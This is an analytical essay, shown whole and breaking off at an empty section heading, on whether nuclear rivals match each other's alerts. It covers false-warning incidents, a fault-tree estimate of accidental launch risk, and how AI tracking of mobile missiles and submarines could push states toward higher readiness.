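Most of those years came before nuclear weapons existed, and Leng's Cold War results differ. Soviet leaders were more likely to respond in kind to peaceful American actions than to American threats. That fits the record of alerts, in which the superpowers matched each other most fully when standing down.

He also found that when two states had similar military power, a government that failed in one crisis usually bargained more coercively in the next. An alert in the second crisis might then be more a response to the earlier failure than to the rival's current actions, but a researcher looking only at the second crisis could easily mistake it for matching.

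The political scientists Paul Hensel and Paul Diehl studied targets that did not respond militarily. In Crescenzi and colleagues' summary, targets were less likely to respond when little was at stake, when the threat did not involve force, or when they were much weaker than their opponent. A nuclear alert involves no force, and the Soviet Union was much the weaker nuclear power in 1960 and 1962, so these results would roughly predict its restraint in those years. However, a history of conflict made a response more likely, which suggests that long-standing rivals such as India and Pakistan are more likely to respond.

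In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) studied how the three powers behaved day to day, not just in crises. Researchers in this tradition score each reported event for hostility or cooperation and total the scores by week, month or year. They then test whether a state's score depends more on its own past behaviour or on how others have treated it. Goldstein and Freeman found a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity in all three states. Their book, *Three-Way Street*, covers about forty years of relations. None of the three states became more cooperative after hostile treatment, which counts against the deterrence model as a description of everyday relations. In later work on the United States and China, Goldstein described "weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia", meaning that each side gave back less than it received.

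The scores can conceal what each state did. On the scale of the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, one of the main sources for this research, a verbal threat has a weight of 16, while economic sanctions and increases in military capabilities share a category with a weight of 29. Sanctions imposed in response to an alert could therefore look like a response in kind. William Dixon found that the United States often answered Soviet military moves in another area of policy, so the absence of a second alert does not mean that the first had no effect.

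Other researchers doubt that there was much short-term reciprocity. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward also studied the three powers and concluded that each state's past behaviour explained its actions better than its rivals' latest moves did. Crises pushed relations away from a normal level of hostility, and they then drifted back to it. Rajmaira later found a similar pattern between India and Pakistan, where long memories mattered more than quick exchanges. If this is right, matching may have more to do with standing postures than with crisis alerts. But these results could also reflect the unit of time, since two moves in the same month or year look simultaneous even if one caused the other.

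These patterns can also change. Goldstein and Freeman concluded in 1990 that the three powers had established enough reciprocal cooperation to rule out a return to major hostility, but later events proved them wrong.

In a more recent study, *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) tested the spiral and deterrence models and found support for neither in its classic form. They used a machine-learning model to predict, from the actions in 475 crises, how many steps of the narrative remained at each point. Mobilisations, weapons tests and ultimatums usually meant that a crisis was far from over, while intense fighting meant that it was nearly over. They stress that these are only correlations, and that preparations for battle naturally come before the battle. The study offers little direct evidence on matching because it measured how long crises lasted rather than whether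 rivals copied each other.

### Arms races and last year's budget

Richardson's equations imply that a state will spend more on arms after its rival does. To test them on the years before the First World War, Richardson added together the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary and plotted the yearly increases against the total. The points lay almost on a straight line.

He had only four increases, and adding the two alliances together hid what each was doing. If both alliances follow his equations, their total changes at a rate of (k − a)(x + y) + 2g. The slope of the line therefore gives the difference between reaction and drag, but not the strength of either. An outside cause that grew steadily on both sides could also produce such a line.

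Cold War researchers kept the two sides apart, typically with an equation of this form:

x(t) = b·x(t − 1) + k·y(t − 1) + g

One state's spending this year, x(t), depends on its own spending last year and on its rival's. The coefficient b measures inertia and equals 1 − a in Richardson's version, while k again measures the reaction to the rival.

Crescenzi and colleagues judge that Richardson's model has limited empirical support. They reproduce a list by Goldstein and Freeman that sorts studies of the superpowers and China by whether they found reciprocity. The four that found none, published between 1977 and 1981, were all about arms spending or arms races. Three of the four that found it to be a general norm were about negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Ward's 1984 study of the arms race, which looked at weapons stockpiles as well as budgets, is among those that found reciprocity in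 only some states. One possible reason for the difference is that a defence ministry may need ten years to respond to a new bomber, while diplomats can respond to a concession the next day.

That delay is one reason inertia explained so much. Most of a defence budget pays for people, bases and projects the government has already approved, so officials start from last year's figure and adjust it. Domestic industries and armed services also resist cuts, whatever the rival does.

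Another reason is that strong inertia is statistically hard to distinguish from a strong reaction when two budgets rise gradually together, especially with only a few decades of annual figures. Suppose both states spend 100 and g is zero. The equation gives 100 for next year if b is 0.9 and k is 0.1, but also if both are 0.5. The two versions give different predictions only when the states' spending differs. If the rival's spending jumped to 120, the first would predict 102 and the second 110.

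Governments also had to guess what their rivals were spending. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence. A researcher who used the revised estimates for years before 1976 would be testing whether American officials reacted to figures they did not have at the time.

Goldstein and Freeman also discuss the possibility that great powers act on good forecasts of each other's behaviour. A government that expected a rival's build-up might begin its own at the same time or even earlier. The rival would then be the cause, but researchers looking for delayed reactions would miss it.

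The weak results on spending thus do not show that rivals ignored each other. They also provide little evidence about crisis alerts, since commanders can raise readiness within hours and without a new budget. They are more relevant to standing postures, which depend on weapons, crews and warning systems that take years to build.

### Matching in peacetime deployments

Governments sometimes say that a deployment responds to a rival's, which makes the reaction easier to trace. In November 1983 new American medium-range missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that the Soviet Union would place more missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. He said it would also deploy weapons at sea to pose an equivalent threat to the United States. In 1984 Soviet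 missile submarines patrolled closer to the American coast, which shortened the flight time of their missiles.

This is better evidence of matching than most of the crisis alerts provide. The Soviet Union named the move it was answering, acted soon afterwards, and copied the feature it said worried it most, the short warning time. But Soviet missile submarines had patrolled off the American coast since the late 1960s, so part of the change was publicity. NATO had also presented its own missiles as an answer to the SS-20, a medium-range missile that the Soviet Union had been deploying since the 1970s, so which side appears to be matching the other depends on where the account begins.

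Announced reasons can also be pretexts, as Russia's may have been when it dropped its limit on medium-range missiles in August 2025.

Other differences in standing posture lasted for decades. The United States kept armed bombers on alert for much of the Cold War, which the Soviet Union never routinely did. Soviet long-range missiles went on standing alert years after American ones. The Soviet Union could have been slowly matching the United States, but it may just have needed longer to build silos and a warning system.

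### Why the evidence is weak

Seven Cold War cases are too few to estimate precisely how often states match each other's moves. If the autumn of 1962 counts as a match and the other six cases do not, the observed rate is one in seven, or 14%. If the cases were independent, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to 58%, so matching could be very rare or could happen more than half the time.

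A broader definition would add cases. Leitenberg argues that leaders threatened or considered nuclear use far more often than the usual short list of superpower crises suggests, and he includes an alleged Pakistani alert in 1991. But many of these episodes were private discussions, which a rival could not respond to without knowing about them.

Secrecy could bias the estimate in either direction. Matching was more common than it looks if Soviet replies to American alerts remain hidden in Russian archives, and rarer if governments have hidden alerts that drew no reply.

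Common causes are harder to adjust for. A severe crisis gives both governments reason to raise their readiness, so their alerts would tend to coincide even if neither reacted to the other. A researcher can try to compare crises of equal severity, but people often judge a crisis severe partly because forces went on alert. Adjusting for severity might then remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

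The databases also include only episodes that looked threatening. Suppose states order 100 alerts and rivals match 10 of them. If all 10 matched alerts lead to recognised crises but only a fifth of the other 90 do, the database will contain 10 matched alerts and 18 unmatched ones. Matching will seem to happen 36% of the time, although the true rate is 10%.

### What would a convincing test need?

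A good historical test would need to show when each side gave its orders, preferably to the hour, and that each had detected the other's alert. It would also need records of what leaders thought they were responding to. The Cuban missile crisis comes closest, but even there Kennedy's speech, the blockade and the move to DEFCON 3 happened at almost the same time.

Alerts that had nothing to do with the rival would be the most useful for detecting matching. An exercise tape set off American alert measures in 1979, and the terrorist attacks of 2001 led to another alert. Any rise in Soviet or Russian nuclear readiness after these alerts would have been good evidence of matching. But such alerts are rare, and in 2001 Russia knew the reason for the alert.

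Scheduled nuclear exercises could supply more cases. Planners set the dates months ahead, so the exercises cannot be a response to what a rival does that week. Researchers could use satellite images and radio intercepts to compare the rival's readiness during exercises with its readiness in ordinary weeks. If the rival took extra precautions in 30% of exercise weeks and 10% of ordinary ones, researchers would need about 60 weeks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for the time of year, because Russia has often held its own nuclear exercise in October, the same month as NATO. The study would probably still underestimate the response to a real alert, because a rival usually knows when it is watching an exercise.

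## Does the risk of war rise when both sides are on alert?

An alert lowers the risk of war in one way and raises it in another. It makes weapons harder to destroy, so a rival gains less by striking first. But it brings those weapons closer to use, and officers may need less evidence to believe that an attack has begun. If two states go on alert together, both have better-protected forces, but each is more exposed to the other's mistakes.

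### How an alert can make war less likely

Bombers are the clearest example of how going on alert can protect forces. A missile from a nearby submarine could destroy a parked bomber within minutes, but the bomber might escape if its crew is aboard and the engines are running. In June 1980 the US Air Force sent bomber crews to their aircraft because of a false warning. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), defended the order as "a prudent step". Bombers would have very little time to get away, and starting their engines does not commit them to an attack.

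Even critics of nuclear alerts accept part of this argument. The political scientist Paul Bracken agrees in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that a country is less likely to attack a rival that has an effective warning system. The former US arms control official Christopher Ford (2010) describes a trade-off in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of an accident.

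Suppose an alert cuts the chance of a deliberate first strike during a crisis from 2% to 0.5%, but raises the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1% to 1%. The total risk falls from 2.1% to 1.5%. But if the chance of a deliberate strike starts at only 0.2%, and the alert cuts it to 0.05%, the total rises from 0.3% to about 1%. An alert is therefore most useful when a state's forces are vulnerable and its rival is seriously tempted to attack.

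An alert adds less to the safety of the United States and Russia because they have submarines. Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) makes the same argument against launching American land-based missiles on warning. But each American strategic warhead has an assigned target, and according to the lecture, this has given the command in charge a "use it or lose it" mentality. Even a force large enough to deter an attack could be too small to carry out the war plan after one.

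### How often are warnings false?

American officers assess a possible attack through a series of conference calls. A missile display conference links the duty officers at the main command posts. If the threat still seems possible, a threat assessment conference brings in senior commanders, who can start moving forces to safety. A missile attack conference brings in the president.

Most alarms go no further than the first conference call. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Two led to threat assessment conferences, and none led to a missile attack conference. Two more threat assessment conferences followed in the first half of 1980.

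The four alarms had quite different causes:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), William Odom wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" he thought were left.
- On 9 November 1979 the NORAD exercise tape put 1,400 Soviet missiles on the warning screens. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president.
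- In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and the first estimate of where one might land included part of Oregon. Officers settled the matter in five minutes.
- On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip put the digit 2 in place of some of the zeros in a routine message that reported the number of incoming missiles.

Two of these false alarms began inside the computers, so comparing satellite and radar data could not have prevented them. The comparison did help officers recognise the alarms as false.

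Outsiders know far less about Russian false alarms than about American ones. The most serious known case came in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Relations between the United States and Russia were fairly good at the time, and Russia did not launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), know of no other false warning that led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response.

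### When tension counts as evidence

The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later US defence secretary, distinguished strategic warning, which indicates that an attack is about to happen, from tactical warning, which indicates that one is under way. Strategic warning comes from intelligence about a rival's preparations, and tactical warning comes from satellites and radar.

Bruce Blair's 1993 book, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence. NORAD needed positive signs from any two of them to judge with high confidence that an attack was under way. In calm times, that meant both satellites and radar had to detect something. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. Launch under attack could then become launch on warning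 without any change in official policy.

NORAD feared that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, so in a crisis it was prepared to treat one as a sign of attack.

It makes sense to take tension into account. Suppose a satellite signal is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than otherwise. If the chance of an attack was one in a million before the signal, it is about one in a thousand afterwards. If tension had already raised the chance to one in a thousand, the same signal would raise it to about 50%. Blair worried that the rule gave general tension as much weight as a sensor that had detected something. A crisis can last for weeks, and the rule would require only one more sign throughout.

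The rule is especially dangerous when both sides are on alert. If a rival raises its readiness as a precaution, that could count as intelligence of a coming attack, which is one of the two signs needed to conclude that the rival is attacking.

Russian practice in a crisis seems to have been similar. Radar data alone could then produce a "missile attack" signal, although the criteria were somewhat stricter and operators might track the target for longer. Blair's evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to his publisher's page for *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, he relied on discussions with American and Russian experts, including former Russian launch officers. He was describing Cold War practice, and the current rules are secret.

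### Two warning systems that watch each other

In a 1983 book, Bracken wrote that nuclear forces had become "tightly coupled", meaning that a small disturbance in one place quickly affects the whole force. In older armies, one part could be defeated without the rest reacting. Each superpower also watched the other's forces and even its warning system, so he thought the two sides' forces had in some respects become a single system and could push each other to higher alert levels. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation adds that if a false alarm led one side to take precautions, the other side's response might seem to confirm the alarm.

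The June 1980 false alarm shows how coupling works within one country. The officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically led the Pacific command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Journalists later asked whether Soviet officers might detect such measures and start a "chain reaction". The National Security Archive reports that an American defence official would not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

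A case from April 1978 comes closer to showing both systems at work. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. In Bracken's account, the United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft, partly to show that it had noticed. Soviet sensors apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual area. The American nuclear response seems to have calmed matters, but Bracken thinks that in a crisis the dispersal might have looked like preparation for an attack.

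Several false signs may also arrive together. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey, that a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British bomber had been shot down there and that a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had crashed because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. But because the reports came together, they seemed to support one another, and one general reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

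Bracken's argument is more convincing about how a spiral of alerts could start than about how far it would go. In 1983 an American intelligence chief saw Soviet precautions and advised against responding to them, so people can still stop such a spiral. But Bracken is right that they have less time and more confusing information when both forces are on high alert.

### Accidents that alerts make possible

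Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses that happened while forces were on alert. One of his best-known cases is from the Cuban missile crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reports that a missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a routine test when American forces went to DEFCON 3. Crews there then fitted nuclear warheads to nine other missiles. The test still went ahead on 26 October, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. A Soviet observer who knew the base had gone to war readiness would have seen a missile launch from it at the height of the crisis.

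Different parts of the organisation were following their own plans when they ran the test and armed the missiles. Neither action was a malfunction, and the danger came from the combination. Sagan borrows a term from the study of industrial disasters and calls such events "normal accidents", which complicated systems will sometimes produce however carefully people run them.

Optimists can point out that all these accidents ended safely. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in 1980 the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because trained people recognised the errors. Sagan replied that the same errors might have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would have been more nervous. A false alarm that ends well could show either that the safeguards work or that everyone was lucky, a problem he called the "catch 22 of close calls".

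Hart and Goldwater's account partly supports both views. Officers saw within minutes that the warnings made no sense, partly because different command posts had different numbers on their screens. A more consistent error would have been harder to spot. The air force changed its procedures afterwards. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, but under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first. This reduced protection somewhat but lowered the risk of an unnecessary alert.

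### Estimating the risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the risk that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

In calm times, an alarm in the model leads to a launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, officers pass it on to the president, and the president decides to launch. The model assumes that Russian procedures are equivalent. A crisis adds another route to launch, because an ordinary first-stage alarm, the kind that leads to a display conference, counts as a more serious one if nobody can explain it before the decision time runs out.

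For each route, the model multiplies the yearly number of alarms by the probability of every later step, then adds the results. If the total is x launches a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−x). These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
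| First-stage alarms a year in each country | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–83 |
| More serious alarms a year in each country | 0 or 2 | US records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain a first-stage alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches in calm times | One in three on average | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

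The time it takes to explain an alarm matters most in a crisis. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes to decide, the model's formula is:

chance unresolved = exp(−w/y)

At 149 first-stage alarms a year, the middle value in the American records, each side would see about 12 in a 30-day crisis. If an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average to resolve (y) and leaders have 16 minutes to decide (w), about 1% of alarms would still be unresolved when time runs out. Sixteen minutes is the most likely value for Russia facing land-based missiles under launch on warning. With 8 minutes to decide, about 10% would be unresolved.

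The same formula gives a rough idea of the effect of matching. The table assumes that an unresolved alarm is dangerous only in a state that has switched to launch on warning.

| States on launch on warning | Decision time | Unresolved alarms expected in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 minutes | 0.13 | 12% |
| Both | 16 minutes | 0.25 | 22% |
| Both | 8 minutes | 2.5 | 92% |

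Putting a second state on alert doubles the expected number of unresolved false alarms because two warning systems can now make a dangerous mistake. If the alerts also halve the decision time, perhaps because submarines move closer to their targets, the number rises by roughly another factor of ten. An unresolved alarm is still far from certain to lead to a launch, since officers and leaders can refuse to believe it.

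In the model, waiting for a second type of sensor would leave Russia about 11 minutes instead of 16, and about 4% of alarms would last longer than that.

### The results

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values from these ranges. Their June 2013 preprint gives the following median annual probabilities of a mistaken launch.

| Policy | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
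|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One state at lower alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both at lower alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| One state keeps its submarines far from the other's coast | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both keep their submarines far away | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

A constant yearly risk of 0.009 would add up to about 36% over 50 years, and one of 0.003 to about 14%. But the model's 90% range for the 0.009 estimate runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, or from one launch in 5,000 years to one in 14.

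The benefit of a lower alert follows almost directly from the assumptions that the two countries contribute equally to the risk and that a false alarm does no harm in a country at lower alert. Halving one country's share therefore removes a quarter of the total risk. The calculation leaves out any increase in the risk of a deliberate attack, and it assumes that neither side can reliably tell when the other has lowered its alert level.

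Moving submarines farther away helps more because leaders in the model have almost no time to respond to a missile launched from nearby. If half of Russia's 12 alarms in a 30-day crisis looked like such missiles, five or six would remain unresolved. With that many, the model's result depends heavily on whether people dismiss warnings they cannot explain.

The model's mean yearly risk is about 0.02, and half of it comes from crises, although given its inputs, crises take up little more than half a day in an average year. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a calm one. This difference comes largely from the model's assumptions that, in a crisis, both states accept evidence from one sensor and leaders are more willing to launch.

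### How far can the model be trusted?

Thirty-seven years without a mistaken launch is only weak evidence about the yearly risk. It rules out a risk above about 8% with 95% confidence, but it is consistent with almost any lower figure.

The model can also be checked against judgements of a single crisis. Dividing its mean yearly risk from crises by the average yearly chance of having one suggests that roughly one crisis in three would lead to a mistaken launch. In *CMC at 60*, the engineer Martin Hellman (2022) collected judgements of the overall danger of war in 1962. Kennedy reportedly put it between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in 100, and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. The model's estimate is therefore close to Kennedy's, the highest of the three, although it covers only war that starts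 with a mistaken launch.

Hellman had earlier estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1%, close to the model's 0.9%. This agreement gives the model only limited support, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises happen from Hellman.

Some of the inputs are little more than guesses. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a false warning, so the model starts from complete uncertainty and adjusts for the one known case. This gives a probability of one in three for calm times, which seems high. Oddly, the method also gives a higher probability that officers will pass on the next false alarm if there have been fewer false alarms in the past, because there are then fewer examples of officers correctly dismissing them.

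The alarm data are also old. NORAD stopped releasing its figures in the mid-1980s, so the model is based on seven years of American records and on the assumption that Russia's were similar. The model also predates the current interest in adding AI to early warning. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any single number.

Other assumptions could make the risk look too low. The exponential formula treats very long alarms as rare. If 90% of alarms took an average of 2.5 minutes to explain and the other 10% took an average of 12.5, the overall average would still be 3.5 minutes, but about 3% of alarms would outlast a 16-minute decision time, compared with 1% under the exponential formula. The model also treats false alarms as independent, whereas the swans and the fighter escort of 1956 looked alarming partly because the reports came together.

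The model's most important limitation for studying matching alerts is that it takes crises as given, so one side's alert cannot provoke the other's, lengthen the crisis or produce more false alarms. If Bracken is right, all of these could happen, and the danger of two simultaneous alerts would be greater than the combined danger of two separate ones. The model does not estimate this extra danger.

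*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's later paper for RAND, adds fault trees for a conventional war that escalates and for a mistake by Russia's automated retaliation system, but gives no new overall probability. It also draws attention to one-sided crises, such as the one in 1983, in which only one government believes that war may be close. The other sees no reason to postpone an exercise or a missile test that its rival might mistake for an attack.

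## How could AI push nuclear states to higher alert?

Governments mostly raise their nuclear readiness because they doubt their weapons would survive an attack, or that an order to use them would get through in time. AI could deepen both doubts. A state might respond by dispersing its missiles, letting junior commanders fire without permission, or planning to launch on warning. AI could also reduce these doubts, because software that helps an attacker search for missiles can also be used to hide them.

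Most of the systems involved use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Rule-based automation is much older, and nuclear forces have used it for decades (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*).

### Finding missiles that move

Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear missiles that they can move by road. Unlike a silo, a launcher on the road is fairly safe as long as nobody knows where it is. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) estimates that Cold War photographs and radio intercepts took two to four days to process, by which time a launcher could have moved several times. He expects any solution to come from AI combining many partial clues, rather than from a single sensor. The clues could include drone video, radar images, hacked security cameras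 and signals from missile crews' phones.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) describes how software could learn what an ordinary week looks like at a missile base and pick out an unusual convoy. The arrival of warhead guards or a senior commander might be one of the clues. Bracken compares the method to the phone apps that American car insurers give drivers a discount for using. The app records speed and location, and from the pattern the insurer can work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving, and how the driving changes after an hour in a pub.

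Satellites are producing far more data for such software to analyse. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain that satellites with ordinary cameras can't see at night or through thick cloud, so they get usable pictures of a place on land about 30% of the time. Radar satellites have neither problem, but they used to be very expensive. A 2007 estimate for the US Congress put the cost of designing and building 21 of them at $33–46 billion. A Finnish company has since launched 18 small ones for $5–10 million each. Each covers much less ground, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch continuously.

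Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest. He thought AI would help mainly by shrinking the area that an attacker has to search and then bomb.

A mobile launcher can drive away while the attacking missile is in flight, so the attacker has to cover the whole area the launcher could have reached. If the launcher can go in any direction, that area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, an attacker whose last sighting is an hour old when it fires has to cover nine times the area it would if it had just seen the launcher. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying one launcher this way would take from several to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher had to stay on a single road, and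 at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive off them.

### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, with 20 dispersed and 80 in garrison. An attack destroys 95% of those in garrison, so four survive. If the attacker finds and hits 10% of the dispersed launchers, another 18 survive, for a total of 22. If AI raises the share of dispersed launchers found and hit to 70%, only six of them survive and the total falls to 10. The state can bring the total back up to 20 by dispersing 60 launchers instead of 20.

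In general, if the state disperses D launchers and the attacker destroys a share t of them:

survivors = 0.05 × (100 − D) + (1 − t) × D

The table gives the result for other cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of dispersed launchers hit | None dispersed | 20 dispersed | 60 dispersed | All 100 dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 22 | 56 | 90 |
| 50% | 5 | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| 70% | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
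| 90% | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

As the attacker gets better at tracking dispersed launchers, the state at first has a reason to disperse more of them. To keep 22 survivors, it would have to disperse 38 launchers if the attacker could hit half of those dispersed, and 68 if the attacker could hit 70%. Above 78%, even dispersing all 100 would leave fewer than 22. At 95%, dispersal would not save any launchers, because those on the road would be no safer than those in garrison.

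The state could then build a larger arsenal, but it would need 400 launchers to be left with 20, and building them would take years. It could adopt launch on warning sooner if it had satellites or radars good enough to detect an attack.

Some governments might turn to launch on warning well before tracking is nearly perfect. Dispersing 60 launchers saves 51 if the attacker can hit 10%, but only 15 if it can hit 70%. Dispersal presumably carries about the same risk of causing an accident or frightening the rival in both cases. A government that weighed that risk against the number of launchers saved might keep them at home and plan to fire them quickly. Better tracking could therefore raise readiness without putting more launchers on the road.

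Missile defences would make each lost launcher matter more. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts the American stock at 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing two interceptors at each of 22 single-warhead missiles would let four or five through on average, while firing four at each of 10 missiles would let through fewer than one. In practice, the defence would do worse, because decoys cost an attacker far less than interceptors cost a defender.

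### Why tracking matters most once an alert has begun

In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrison. In the example, if none has dispersed, five survive a surprise attack regardless of how good the attacker's tracking is. The attacker would already know where the launchers were, though it would still need to find the submarines at sea.

Tracking starts to matter when launchers leave their bases, usually because of a crisis. AI might therefore affect everyday readiness less than what happens after a state orders an alert. The exception would be a state that expected to disperse its launchers too late and so kept more of them on patrol all the time.

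According to Bracken, a leader in a crisis would have to choose between leaving launchers in garrison, where they are an easy target, and dispersing them, which may convince the rival that an attack is coming. Schelling saw much the same trap in the mobilisations of 1914. AI could make it worse by helping the rival detect the preparations earlier. If a state needs 12 hours to disperse 60 launchers at a steady pace, a rival that notices halfway through can still catch 30 in garrison. If it notices the day before, because crews are returning from leave, it can catch all 60. Fetter and Sankaran warn that such early detection could make a pre-emptive strike look attractive to a government that already thought war was imminent.

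Bracken breaks an alert into steps that a rival might detect, from moving missiles and warheads to sending the codes that unlock them. He writes that no country keeps warheads on its mobile missiles in peacetime. That is doubtful for Russia, which can fire many of its long-range missiles within minutes. In states that do store warheads separately, better surveillance could reduce the safety that slow preparation has provided. A rival that knew exactly where launchers were could also attack them with conventional weapons, and its leaders might find that easier to order than a nuclear strike.

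### Decoys and disguises

Mobile launchers have cheap defences against detection. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles because the countermeasures cost little or were already available. Lalwani mentioned decoy vehicles and netting over roads. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher disguised as a commercial truck.

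Disguise works well because even a small error rate produces many false targets. Suppose software has to pick out 100 launchers among 100,000 similar trucks. If it recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers, it will flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks. Firing five warheads at each would take about 5,500 warheads, roughly three times as many as the United States has deployed.

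The software may also overestimate its own accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that was trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Researchers have also found that tiny changes to an image, which people cannot see, can make such software misclassify it, and that changes that work against one system often work against others. AI has improved a great deal since that test, which *Defense One* reported in 2021, but an attacker still could not test its software against disguises that its rival was saving for a war.

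Pimpale thinks a state with much better AI could see through new disguises faster than its rival could invent them. That seems more plausible in a rivalry lasting years than in the hours before an attack, when the attacker would have no chance to learn from its mistakes.

These defences are better at preventing a disarming strike than the fear of one. A state needs only a modest doubt about its weapons' safety to begin dispersing them, even though an attacker would have to be nearly certain of finding them all. Winter-Levy expects most states to keep a second-strike capability, but to take more risks in doing so. For example, launchers that drive faster to avoid detection will have more accidents. AI could therefore lead to more alerts even if it never made a successful first strike possible.

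### Searching the oceans

Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that can detect wakes. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors.

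Physics limits how far better analysis can help find submarines. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite could detect only if its operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots, a submarine leaves no detectable waves, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves, and a defender can confuse listeners by playing recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

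A temporary breakthrough in tracking submarines would have a precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

A state that feared a breakthrough in finding submarines could send more of its own to sea, as France reportedly did in 2022 for other reasons. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each submarine, the chance that at least one escapes is 50% with one at sea and about 88% with three. But this assumes that finding one doesn't help the attacker find the others. A new method that worked against a whole class of submarines would make the extra patrols much less useful. Britain would have the most to fear because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

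### Cyber attacks on command systems

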